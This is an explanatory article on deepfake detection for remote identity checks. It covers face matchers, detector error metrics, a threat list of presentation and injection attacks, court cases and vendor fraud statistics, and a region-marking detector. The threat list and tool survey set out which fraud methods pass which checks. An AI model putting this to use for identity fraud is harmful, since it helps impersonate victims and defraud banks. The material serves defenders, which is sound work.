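# Detecting manipulated faces and deepfakes in biometric identity verification

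## How a remote face check works and what a detector has to decide

Remote identity verification checks over the internet that a person is the rightful holder of an identity document. Banks use it to open accounts, government agencies to give people access to public services, and online platforms to identify their users. Usually, the person photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence, then takes a selfie or records a short video, and software compares the two faces. Banks often call this electronic "know your customer", or eKYC.

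In a remote check, the service receives the applicant's face only as image data from a device the applicant controls. The applicant could therefore submit a deepfake, which is an image or video of a person that machine-learning software has generated or altered. A deepfake detector is usually a neural network that takes in an image or video and returns a score, which is higher if the material looks fake. The operator sets the score above which the service stops the applicant or checks further. How much a bank needs from a detector depends on what the rest of the check catches, which is less than many people expect.

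### One applicant, step by step

When someone applies for a bank account from a phone, the bank has to check their identity before enrolling them. *Identity Proofing Overview*, a chapter of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this check into three steps. In resolution, the bank collects a document and enough personal details to single out one real person. In validation, it checks whether the document and details are genuine. In verification, it establishes that the applicant is the person the document was issued to.

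In the app, the check begins with a photograph of the passport. Software checks that the page has the right format and security features and shows no signs of tampering. Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, it must also compare the machine-readable lines with the printed text and check that the applicant has the physical document, not a doctored file. The bank then checks the name, date of birth and other details with the issuing authority, or with a source whose data can be traced to one. A thief with a stolen passport can pass all of these checks because the passport is genuine.

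The applicant then submits a selfie or video, and a face matcher compares it with the reference photograph, which is the portrait on the document or, where the bank has access, the one in the issuer's records. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, sometimes by having the applicant blink or turn the head. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki et al., 2025) models these checks as two functions. Face verification takes two face images and returns Verified or NotVerified. Liveness detection takes a sequence of video frames and returns Detected or NotDetected. The service treats the applicant as the rightful holder if the results are Verified and Detected. Real services also use other evidence, such as signals from the device, and some pass doubtful cases to trained staff.

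### Identity vectors and the match threshold

A face matcher uses a neural network, trained on many photographs of many people, to turn each face image into an identity vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushes the vectors of one person's photographs together and those of different people apart. To compare two faces, the matcher measures the distance between their vectors, often as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

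In a made-up example with three numbers per face, the passport portrait gives the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The holder's selfie, taken in different light some years later, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their similarity is 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. A stranger's selfie gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.36 to the portrait and a distance of 0.64. If the bank requires a distance below 0.5, it accepts the holder and rejects the stranger.

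Tightening the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more holders whose photograph is old or poor. Operators usually choose a false match rate, the share of strangers the matcher accepts, and set the threshold to achieve it. The threshold needed for a given rate varies between matchers. *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) lists the similarity that each of four matchers requires for a false match rate of 1%, which ranges from 0.167 to 0.409. Two of those matchers would accept a pair of faces with a similarity of 0.3 as the same person, but the other two would not.

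The false match rate measures how often the system wrongly matches strangers who submit their own unaltered faces, so it doesn't show how often the system would accept someone who submits the victim's face.

### Why a good identity swap passes

An identity swap, or face swap, replaces the face in an image or video with another person's while keeping the pose, expression and lighting. A fraudster can film himself and swap in the face from a stolen passport, so that the victim appears to make the fraudster's movements.

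Many swap generators start from the same kind of measurement that a matcher uses. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large family of methods in which a ready-made face recognition network extracts the victim's identity vector and the generator builds the new face around it. During training, an "identity loss" penalises any output whose vector strays from the victim's. *Facke* (2022), an earlier survey, gives the formula for one widely copied design as one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of the swapped face and the source face, which is the distance from the passport example. Training therefore reduces the same kind of quantity that the bank's matcher checks, so a matcher that accepts a good swap is working as designed.

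Face-swap models depend on the identity information in the source photograph. *NullSwap* (2025) altered source photographs to hide this information, and several swap models then failed to transfer the person's face.

Experiments support this. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, made face-swapped videos of 32 people and ran them through matchers based on two recognition networks, VGG and FaceNet. On untouched videos, the matchers had error rates of 0.03% and 0.00%, respectively. At the same thresholds, the VGG matcher accepted 85.62% of the higher-quality swaps and the FaceNet matcher accepted 95.00%. FaceNet accepted more fakes even though it was more accurate on a standard test of face photographs. The researchers had paired people who looked somewhat alike, which probably raised the acceptance rates.

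Fernando and colleagues' results do not support the idea that better matchers are always worse at rejecting face swaps. They made fakes from videos of 36 people and tested them on five matchers, each set to one false match in 10,000, the limit NIST also sets. The stronger of their two swap methods got through 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the matcher. The weaker one got through 95% of the time with a lightweight matcher meant for phones, but only 23%, 10% and 8% of the time with three others. A stricter matcher therefore does reject swaps that reproduce the identity poorly, but none of the five reliably rejected the good ones, which a defender has to plan for.

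A test in *DiffSwap++* (2025) suggests that replacing one face matcher with another is a weak defence against swaps, even though swap methods are trained with a particular recognition network. The main evaluation used a recognition model called ArcFace. The separate test used another, CosFace, to search for the person whose face had been swapped in. CosFace ranked the right person first in 93.9% to 98.2% of cases for five of seven swap methods, and in 88.2% and 61.8% for the other two. The test was easier to pass than a bank's check because it searched for the nearest face, with no similarity threshold.

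### The kinds of manipulation

Identity swaps are only one way to falsify a face. *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) sorts digital manipulations into four kinds, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) uses the same four.

- An identity swap puts the victim's face on somebody else's head and movements.
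- An expression swap, also called reenactment, leaves the identity alone and makes a face follow another person's movements. It can bring a still portrait to life, so that one photograph of the victim blinks and turns.
- Attribute editing changes features such as age, hair, skin colour or glasses. Consumer apps offer it as a filter, which means that honest applicants may send in edited selfies as well.
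- A fully synthetic face shows nobody. Paired with a forged document that carries the same face, it gives the matcher two images that agree and no real victim who might complain.

A morph, which is a portrait blended from two people so that a matcher accepts both, falls outside this list. It is already in the identity document before any selfie is taken, so the system has to deal with it when comparing the live face with the photograph on file.

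Unlike an identity swap, an expression swap starts with the victim's own face, which is why it can pass the matcher. In Fernando and colleagues' test, output from the best portrait-animation method passed each of the five matchers 92% to 100% of the time at the strict setting. A weaker method lost so much of the person's likeness that three of the five matchers accepted at most 2% of its output.

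Three families of generator produce most of this material. An autoencoder uses an encoder to compress a face into a short code and a decoder to rebuild the face from it. The original deepfakes of 2017 used one encoder trained on two people and a separate decoder for each. Encoding one person's face and rebuilding it with the other's decoder put the first person's expression on the second person's face. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise to real images step by step and learning to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into a new image, guided by a chosen identity.

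Early autoencoders needed separate training for every pair of people, with plenty of footage of both. Later methods work for people absent from the training data and take the identity from a photograph, such as the one on a stolen document. This change probably mattered most for identity checks. Video quality has since improved as well. *DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to keep the inserted identity steady from frame to frame, whereas older methods that treated each frame separately often flickered. Diffusion still takes a lot of computation for live use, which *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) attempts to reduce.

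### Right person, live person, authentic images

A remote check has to establish that the face belongs to the person on the document, that a live person is in front of the camera, and that the images are authentic, meaning that a real camera recorded them and nobody altered them afterwards. One of these can easily be true when another is false, though people often group all three under "face verification".

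In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows the phone's camera something false, such as a printed photograph of the victim. The matcher correctly accepts the face because it is the victim's, and the images are authentic because the camera recorded what was in front of it. Only a liveness check can detect that the camera is filming a photograph rather than a live person.

If the thief with the stolen passport films himself, the result is an unaltered video of a live person who is not the passport's owner. A deepfake detector that calls this video genuine is correct, even though the application is fraudulent. The matcher has to detect that his face differs from the passport photo.

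In the third case, the fraudster runs a face swap in real time and feeds the result to the bank's app through a virtual camera, which is software that the phone or computer treats as a camera. Replacing the camera's picture like this is called an injection attack. In Amada and colleagues' analysis, the fake images pass both of their functions. Face verification returns Verified because the generated face resembles the one on the document, and liveness detection returns Detected because the fake can copy any requested movement.

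NIST draws the same distinction in its requirements. It states that comparing a captured face with a reference "does not prevent these attacks", and that liveness checks help, because a forgery must also get past them, but do not cover every case. It therefore asks for separate controls that check whether a genuine sensor produced the video, and for the submitted media to be analyzed for signs of forgery.

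The detector also has to check that both images are authentic. If the passport photograph is morphed, the matcher can accept the wrong person even when the applicant, the camera and the video are all real.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector can make two kinds of error, and the measures for them come from liveness testing. The missed-attack rate, or APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The genuine-user rejection rate, or BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate), is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. Both rates depend on the score threshold for classifying an attempt as an attack. Raising the threshold rejects fewer genuine users but lets more attacks through.

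The table lists ten invented attempts, five attacks and five genuine ones, with scores from two imaginary detectors. A higher score means "more likely fake".

| Attempt | Truth | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | attack | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 3 | attack | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | attack | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | attack | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 6 | genuine | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 7 | genuine | 0.40 | 0.40 |
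| 8 | genuine | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | genuine | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | genuine | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, detector A catches all five attacks but wrongly flags attempt 6, so its APCER is 0% and its BPCER is 20%. Detector B misses attempt 5 but flags no genuine users, so its APCER is 20% and its BPCER is 0%.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. A and B both have an EER of 20%, meaning that each misses one attack in five and flags one genuine user in five at that threshold. The threshold is about 0.72 for A and about 0.42 for B.

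The AUC is the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, and it covers all thresholds. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the equivalent definition that is easiest to compute, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, with ties counting half. Five attacks and five genuine attempts make 25 pairs. Detector A orders 20 of them correctly and gets the other five wrong because attempt 6, which is genuine, outscores every attack. Detector B also orders 20 correctly and gets five wrong because attempt 5, an attack, scores below every genuine attempt. Both have an AUC of 80%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

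The two detectors have the same EER and AUC, but they would perform very differently for a bank that cannot turn away honest customers. If the bank allows no false alarms among these ten attempts, detector B still catches four of the five attacks. Detector A catches none, because its threshold must be above 0.95 to avoid flagging attempt 6, and every attack scores below that threshold. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is written TDR at FDR (true detect rate at false detect rate). At an FDR of 0%, the TDR is 80% for B and 0% for A.

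A detector with an AUC of 99% can still miss every attack. This happens if, out of 1,000 genuine selfies, ten (perhaps badly lit) get higher fakeness scores than every attack, while the other 990 get lower scores than every attack. If the bank allows only one false alarm per 1,000 genuine users, the threshold must be set above at least nine of those ten selfies, which also puts it above every attack.

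In tests by Dang and colleagues, some detectors with high AUCs missed most fakes at very low false-alarm rates. One detector, based on the VGG16 image network, had an AUC of 96.95% but caught only 51.14% of fakes at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 0.00% at 0.01%. They also compared two versions of another detector that differed only in the position of an added layer. The first version had a slightly better AUC (99.78% versus 99.64%) and EER (1.79% versus 2.23%), but at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% it caught 28.51% of fakes, while the second caught 83.83%.

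That last gap should be read with caution because the test set held about 25,500 real images, and 0.01% of those is only two or three. A couple of difficult photographs can therefore change the result a lot, and a detection rate at such a strict limit means little unless the number of genuine images is also given. At 0.1%, or about 25 images, the two versions are nearly level at 88.98% and 90.78%. The VGG16 detector is the safer example because its weakness shows at both limits.

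AUC also doesn't measure where scores fall relative to the decision threshold. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* describes a hypothetical detector that gives every fake 0.9 and every real image 0.8. Its AUC is 100%, but with the threshold at 0.5 it flags every image, so its accuracy on equal numbers of fakes and real images is only 50%. Existing detectors can score images too low or too high for their thresholds. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images in general, one detector with an AUC of 0.81 caught only 12% of fakes at its default threshold because it gave almost every image a low score. Another flagged more than half of the real images. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open deepfake detectors, those that decided well at their default setting also had a good AUC, but a good AUC did not guarantee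 good decisions.

Moving the threshold can fix a detector whose only problem is that its scores are too high or too low, but it can't fix detector A, which orders faces wrongly in the score range that matters to the bank. That is why *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasizes the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate alongside AUC. Even 1% may be too high for a bank, since one with 10,000 honest applicants a day would wrongly flag 100 of them.

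## Working out which attacks to expect

A detector's missed-attack rate applies only to the kinds of attack it was tested on. A detector that catches 99% of face swaps can't be relied on to catch a stolen, unaltered video of the victim, because the video contains no manipulation to detect. Before choosing a detector, a bank therefore needs a threat list that pairs each attack it can expect with the check that should stop it. To write one, the bank has to work out what attackers want, what material they have and how that material reaches the service.

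### What attackers want

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a study of face-swapping attacks on remote identity checks, distinguishes bulk account opening from targeted impersonation. The difference affects how strong a check has to be.

A bulk attacker wants accounts for taking out loans or moving stolen money, and any victim will do. If a bank's checks stop 95% of his attempts, he can expect five accounts from 100 stolen documents, and his chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. An impersonator needs one particular person's account or credit. If the bank blocks an identity after three failed attempts, his chance of passing the same checks is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. This formula assumes the attempts are independent, but a fake that has failed once will often fail again, so the real chance is probably lower.

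Bulk attackers leave more traces. In a 2024 investigation, the cybersecurity firm Group-IB found more than 1,100 deepfake attempts on an Indonesian lender's loan applications. They came from only 45 devices, about 24 attempts each. There may have been even fewer phones, because many of the Android devices had identical attributes, which suggested that one handset was running several copies of the lender's app. The lender could see this pattern only by comparing applications.

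Account recovery is a third target. A customer who has lost a phone or password may regain access by taking a new selfie, and an attacker who passes that check gets an account that already has money and a history. The stage at which fraud occurs varies by industry. According to Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025), a press release from a company that sells identity checks, 67% of fraud attempts in sectors with sign-up bonuses, such as cryptocurrency, come at onboarding. At payment firms, 82% target the login to existing accounts, and at digital-first banks 55% do. These figures can help identify where to look for attacks, but they don't measure how many deepfakes to expect, because many of those attempts use stolen passwords or phishing and never reach a face check.

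### Material and route

Most attackers start with a real person's identity document. They buy stolen ones, collect them from social media or trick people into sending them. Others forge a document or generate one with AI. Group-IB describes malware that collects victims' facial data, documents and text messages, so an impersonator can get the bank's one-time codes as well as the face.

For the selfie, the attacker may have a photograph of the victim, a prepared video or a face swap that runs in real time. He can redo a prepared video until it looks right, but it cannot respond to a prompt he did not foresee. A real-time swap can respond, usually with some delay and loss of quality. In the Indonesian case, the fraudsters used the victim's stolen card for both the document image and the selfie. They made the selfie by editing the card's portrait, changing the clothing and hairstyle, presumably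 so that it would not look like a copy of the card.

The material then reaches the service either in front of the camera, as a presentation attack, or in place of the camera's picture, as an injection attack. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, the 2027 edition of the company's annual fraud report, sorts injection into four routes:

- A virtual camera supplies recorded or generated video to the app.
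- An emulator, which is software that imitates a phone on a computer, supplies stored images as if they came from the phone's camera.
- The attacker sends images straight to the service's servers and skips the app's camera step.
- Hardware replaces the signal between a real camera and the device. This is less common because it takes more equipment and skill.

Entrust adds that a significant share of injected material consists of genuine photographs, videos and documents that belong to someone else. Software that looks for signs of forgery may accept them all.

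### The threat list

Group-IB publishes a small table that pairs document checks with stolen or generated documents, face checks with injection and face swaps, and proof of address with forged bills. The longer list below also shows which checks each attack can pass, because a check adds no protection against an attack that passes it, however accurate the check is against other attacks.

| Attack class | What the service receives | Check that should stop it | Checks it can pass |
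|---|---|---|---|
| Print, mask or screen held up to the camera | A real recording of a false face | Liveness check | Face matcher |
| Prepared face swap or animated portrait, injected | A fake video made in advance | Test that a real camera supplied the video; unpredictable prompts; deepfake detector | Face matcher; liveness check with predictable prompts |
| Real-time face swap, injected | A fake video that follows prompts | Test that a real camera supplied the video; deepfake detector | Face matcher; many liveness checks |
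| Victim's own photograph or video, injected | Authentic images of the right person | Test that a real camera supplied the video; unpredictable prompts | Face matcher; deepfake detector |
| Stolen document with the portrait altered to resemble the fraudster | A doctored document and the fraudster's own selfie | Document checks; comparison with the issuer's photograph | Face matcher; liveness check; deepfake detector that sees only the selfie |
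| Forged document with a fully synthetic face | Two fake images that agree | Confirmation of the details with the issuer; deepfake detector on both images | Face matcher |
| Morph in a genuinely issued document | A real document and a genuine selfie | Morph detection on the reference photograph | Document checks; face matcher; liveness check |
| One group behind many applications | Any of the above, repeated | Comparison of devices and faces across applications | Any check that looks at one application at a time |
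| Customer tricked into completing the check | Genuine images from the right person | Warnings to the customer; monitoring of payments | Every face check |

The face matcher appears in the last column of every row. Tests by Korshunov and Marcel in 2018 and by Fernando and colleagues in 2025 support this for good swaps. The bank still needs the matcher to reject a thief who films his own face, but the threat list should assume that a competent swap will pass it.

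The word "deepfake" covers several of these rows and hides the differences between them. A fraud team that labels every false selfie a deepfake can't tell whether it needs a better detector or a better test of the camera. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reported that the identity verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo had launched a "Digital Taxonomy of Fraud" to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. A shared vocabulary would also help a bank compare its figures with a supplier's. The World Economic Forum advises fraud teams to label cases consistently, with terms such as "suspected face swap" and "timing anomaly", so that confirmed cases can improve the detection models.

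### What the available tools can do

A threat list also has to identify which attacks ordinary fraudsters can carry out. For the World Economic Forum's study, researchers collected widely discussed tools from darknet forums, Telegram channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. They examined 17 that swap faces and eight that inject video.

Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could swap faces in real time, and three of those five offered a virtual camera or a similar way to feed video into a live check. The rest produced finished images or videos on a desktop computer or through a website. An attacker could still inject such a video, but would have to make it before the check. About 11 of the 17 tools were meant for entertainment and social media, four were for professional work such as visual effects, and two appeared to be for security testing.

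The researchers identified weaknesses in timing, lighting and expression that matter to a defender. The swapped face fell out of sync with prompts, and blinks and lip movements came at the wrong moment. Only two tools had better blending for poor light, and those worked mainly on still or recorded material. When the light on the face changed suddenly, the colour or shadows of the swapped area could fail to change with it. Only six tools preserved fine facial movement. Most reproduced it partly or not at all, which makes a fake easier to spot when the service asks for an unexpected movement. Video compression also tended to make seams and flicker more visible, so the researchers advise services to score the video that arrives at their servers, not the preview on the applicant's screen.

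These findings on the face-swapping tools come only from the makers' documentation and websites. The researchers did not run the tools. Makers have reasons to exaggerate, and a tool that advertises real-time swapping may be too slow for a live check. The study concludes that even moderate-quality swaps, combined with injection, can deceive some biometric systems. This is probably true, and fraud cases support it, but reading documentation isn't enough to establish it.

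The researchers report high-level observations and aggregated testing of eight injection tools, without full validation against every commercial identity check. Three tools were free and five cost between about $10 and $3,000. Four intercepted an app's requests to the camera, three installed a virtual camera at the operating-system level, and one combined screen overlays with copied video streams. Most had trouble synchronizing with randomized prompts, and only one partly succeeded. The tools sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser but generally failed against apps with built-in integrity checks. A bank that offers both should therefore list its browser check separately, as the likelier target.

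The number of capable tools is a poor guide to the number of attacks, since many fraudsters can use the same tool. *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, a trade-press account in Biometric Update of a Group-IB white paper, reports prices of $10 to $50 for a made-to-order deepfake image and $1,000 to $10,000 for renting face-swapping software. Fraudsters who buy these services need no technical skill, and one fraudulent loan of a few thousand dollars would cover the cost of many failed attempts.

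The tool collection ended in April 2025, and face-swap methods have improved since. DreamID-V, a diffusion-based method, appeared in 2026. The researchers expected more realistic swaps and more injection attacks within 12 to 15 months of publication, and they expected presentation attacks to persist in the near term. The count of three real-time tools with a route into a live check is best read as a minimum for 2025.

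### Cases from courts and police

In 2025 a man opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank whose app asks for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. He submitted doctored images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's report on the trial in March, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies of their documents when asked. The scheme came to light when one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man.

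DutchNews.nl put the number of accounts at 46 during the trial, while NOS's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) put it at 47 when the Amsterdam court sentenced him in June. The later figure is the better one to cite. The court imposed 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation to the bank, but the court ordered him to pay just over €13,000. He had told the court that somebody else made the images after taking over his computer remotely.

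The 47 accounts are successful attacks, which makes the case more informative than most statistics, but nobody has reported how many applications failed. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post from a company that sells anti-fraud training, notes that public reporting also does not establish whether he uploaded the selfies or injected them. It says a human reviewer, not the automated check, spotted the mismatched selfie. If all the selfies started from one man's face, a search for similar faces among the bank's new customers might have linked the accounts sooner.

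Reports on two Hong Kong cases count both attempts and successes. In the first, in 2023, police arrested six people who had used identity cards stolen from at least eight citizens. According to police figures in The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*, the group opened 54 bank accounts and made up to 90 loan applications to 20 banks and lenders. Four applications succeeded, for HK$200,000 in all. When a lender required facial recognition, the group used a face swap, which worked once. The South China Morning Post reported at least 20 online loan applications that used the technique. If both figures describe the same attempts, the swap succeeded at most 5% of the time. Most of the 54 accounts must then have involved no face check, or one that the group passed in some other way.

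In the second case, the fraudsters altered the identity card instead of the selfie. Police arrested eight people in April 2025. South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) reports that the ring replaced the photographs on lost identity cards with deepfakes that included the fraudsters' own facial features. According to Brightside, the ring used 21 cards to make 44 account applications, and about 30 of the applications (roughly 68%) succeeded.

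Police later announced 22 arrests over a syndicate that had used the same method between September 2024 and April 2025. According to South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*, police suspected its members of laundering more than HK$190 million. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that the syndicate paired the altered card photographs with selfies to pass online identity checks.

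The gap between 5% and 68% does not prove that altering the document works better, since the cases involve different years, different banks and small numbers, and the second success rate comes from a company blog. But altering the document has a clear advantage for the fraudster. If the selfies showed the ring's members as they really looked, a live person was in front of a real camera, and a deepfake detector would have correctly classified the selfie as authentic. The forgery was in the card, so a bank that checks only the selfie for manipulation would miss it. Comparing the selfie with the issuer's own photograph would have a good chance of catching it.

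### What the published figures count

Fraud statistics usually come from companies that sell identity checks, and each company counts the attacks its own systems detect among its own customers. The figures can show that a type of attack exists and roughly whether it is becoming more or less common, but not how often it succeeds, because successful attacks go undetected. An outsider would need the detector's missed-attack rate to estimate that.

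Entrust's most quoted figure, from its 2025 press release, is that deepfakes make up one in five biometric fraud attempts. This is a share of the attempts against face checks that Entrust classified as fraud between September 2024 and September 2025, adjusted for its mix of clients and industries. The total excludes honest applicants, document fraud and any attempt that got through. The other four-fifths were mostly simpler attacks, such as masks, videos played on a screen, and photographs of screens or printouts. Entrust warns that its data may not match the wider market.

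Deepfakes can make up a much larger share of successful attacks than of detected ones. Suppose a system catches about 95% of simple attacks but only half of deepfakes. Counting only the attacks it detects would then understate how many of the successful ones are deepfakes.

| Attack | Attempts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Photographs, screens and masks | 84 | 80 | 4 |

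Deepfakes make up one in five of the attacks caught, but about one in three of those attempted and five in six of those that succeed, so counting only caught attacks understates their share. The count can also overstate it if the system wrongly labels some honest applicants as deepfakes.

The same release reported a 40% rise in injection attacks. The 2027 edition, which covers September 2025 to August 2026, also gives 40%, but as the rise in the rate of injection attacks, while their number rose by 224%. If the rate is the number of injections per check, Entrust processed about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before (3.24 ÷ 1.40), and much of the increase in the number of attacks would reflect the company's own growth. Entrust's detected deepfakes rose by 165%, which by the same calculation is a rise of about 15% per check. This estimate is rough, since Entrust may have adjusted the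 two kinds of figure differently, but a bank planning for its own traffic should use a rate wherever it has the choice.

Entrust's breakdown by industry is useful for listing likely threats. Financial services accounted for 93.5% of the deepfakes it detected in 2026, and attacks on digital-first banks rose by 714%. Fraud rates at traditional banks fell by 81% over the two years in which deepfakes spread. Physical counterfeits still made up 61.1% of document fraud, so a service that spends its whole budget on deepfakes would neglect a common problem.

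iProov, which also sells face verification, published the largest number in circulation. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) compares the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2024. A rise of 1,151% means about 12.5 times as many attacks, which could be an increase from 8 to 100 or from 8,000 to 100,000. The press release gives no counts. It gives a rise of only 14% for the first half of the year and 741% for the whole year, so nearly all of the growth came within a few months, and one busy group could account for much of it. The starting point was probably low. In Group-IB's 2024 investigation, only four of the 45 devices ran iOS. The figure is a good reason to stop treating iPhones as safe, but a poor basis for predicting how many attacks a bank will receive.

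Other companies' growth rates vary as widely. The World Economic Forum quotes a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024 from iProov and an 88% rise in 2025 from Jumio, another identity verification company. These differences reflect the companies' customers, products and definitions as well as attackers' behaviour. A company that releases a better injection detector will report more injections the next month, even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

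Group-IB's white paper records 8,065 attempts between January and August 2025, about 33 a day, to get past a single financial institution's liveness checks with injected deepfake images. All were in loan applications. The published account does not give the number that succeeded or the total number of applications. The number of attempts is also not the number of fraudsters, as the 45 devices in Indonesia show.

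Lim (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* that over 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. These may be the firms under the heaviest attack, and a fake enrolment need not involve a deepfake.

Loss estimates need even more care. Group-IB used its Indonesian case to estimate that deepfake loan fraud could cost the country $138.5 million over three months. It applied the lender's fraud rate of 0.05% (just over 1,000 cases among 2 million users) to 166.2 million economically active Indonesians to get 83,100 cases, then assumed an average loan of $5,000. Those inputs multiply to $415.5 million, exactly three times the published figure. Both figures assume that every economically active Indonesian is as exposed as the customers of one lender that was already under attack.

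Published rates leave a wide range for a bank that has no figures of its own. At 10,000 applications a day, Group-IB's 0.05% would mean about five deepfake attempts, while Entrust's 2026 document fraud rate of 2.5% would mean about 250 fraudulent documents, most involving no deepfake. The bank can narrow the range by working backwards from confirmed fraud. Whenever it closes an account for fraud, it can retrieve the original selfie, document and device record, assign the case to a row of the threat list, and search for other accounts that share the face or the device. This gives it a count of the attacks its checks missed, which no supplier's statistics contain. The count will still be too low because some fraudulent accounts stay undiscovered.

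## Training a detector to find and mark manipulated parts of a face

A deepfake detector is meant to stop three of the attacks in the threat list. Many detectors for still images are plain classifiers that return only a score. Others also produce a map that marks the part of the face they classify as altered. A map could help a bank's reviewer see why the software stopped an applicant. It might also make the classifier more accurate, because a face swap usually leaves the hair, neck and background unchanged, and those areas hold little evidence of forgery.

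Dang and colleagues at Michigan State University tested this second idea in a detector they presented in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The detector is now dated. Its training fakes come from generators older than today's diffusion models, and its AUC was only 64.4% on Celeb-DF, a collection of face swaps it had not trained on. It is still worth studying because the researchers published their image counts, formulas and results for more than a dozen variants, so outsiders can check their conclusions.

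### The images it learned from

In 2019, public collections of fake faces were small or covered only one or two kinds of manipulation. Dang and colleagues assembled the Diverse Fake Face Dataset (DFFD), with 781,727 real images and 1,872,007 fakes, and used a random subset in their experiments.

The real faces come from FFHQ and CelebA, two public sets of portraits from the web, and from the YouTube videos in *FaceForensics++* (2019), a benchmark built on 1,000 real videos. The benchmark also supplied expression swaps and most of the identity-swap methods, and a public website supplied more swapped videos. For attribute editing, the researchers ran real portraits through FaceApp, a consumer app with 28 filters, and StarGAN, a research model. Two GANs, PGGAN and StyleGAN, generated the fully synthetic faces. *Fake-in-Facext* (2025), a project on explaining face forgeries in words, still used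 the collection.

| Images | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30,204 | 2,994 | 25,505 |
| Identity swap | 28,359 | 2,776 | 51,795 |
| Expression swap | 10,212 | 970 | 7,554 |
| Attribute editing | 16,000 | 2,000 | 40,960 |
| Fully synthetic | 39,956 | 3,998 | 35,947 |

Dang and colleagues describe the split as 50% for training, 5% for validation (checking choices along the way) and 45% for testing. The real images roughly follow this split, but by the published counts, 39% of the fakes are in the training set and 57% in the test set, because most of the website's swaps and most of StarGAN's edits went into the test set. Those two sources make up 54% of the fake test images, so they strongly affect any overall detection rate.

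The researchers put each fake in the same part of the data split as the real image it was made from. Otherwise the detector could have scored well in the test partly by recognising photographs from its training. They also took only one frame per second from each video, since neighbouring frames are almost identical.

### Turning pairs of images into masks

To train a network to locate changes in a face, the researchers needed a mask for each training image, a grid with 1 for every altered pixel and 0 for the rest. For a partly altered face, they cropped the fake and its original in the same way so that the two lined up. They then took the absolute difference between the two in red, green and blue at each pixel, converted it to a single grey value and divided by 255, the largest possible difference. They marked a pixel as altered if the result was above 0.1.

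If a swap darkens a pixel on the cheek by 30 levels in all three colours, the result is 30 / 255 = 0.118, so the mask marks the pixel. A neighbouring pixel that changes by 20 levels gives 0.078 and stays unmarked. Real faces get a mask of zeros and fully synthetic faces a mask of ones.

The researchers argue that people can hardly see a change below 10 levels, while one above 25 is significant. That is a reasonable rule for visible changes, but the resulting mask marks only the areas that changed a lot, not every area a program altered. If a generator rebuilds a whole cheek in nearly the original colours, the mask will label that cheek authentic.

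### How the map works inside the network

The researchers added one layer to each of two existing networks, XceptionNet and VGG16, which were already trained to classify everyday photographs.

A network of this kind passes an image through a chain of blocks. Partway along, the image has become a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds numbers that summarise one patch of the picture. In the standard XceptionNet the grid has 19 by 19 cells at this stage, with 728 numbers, or channels, per cell. The extra layer computes one more number for each cell, M, and uses it to turn that cell's features up or down:

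F′ = F ⊙ Sigmoid(M)

Here F is the feature map, ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The same value multiplies every channel of a cell, so a value near 1 leaves the cell almost unchanged and a value near 0 reduces it almost to zero.

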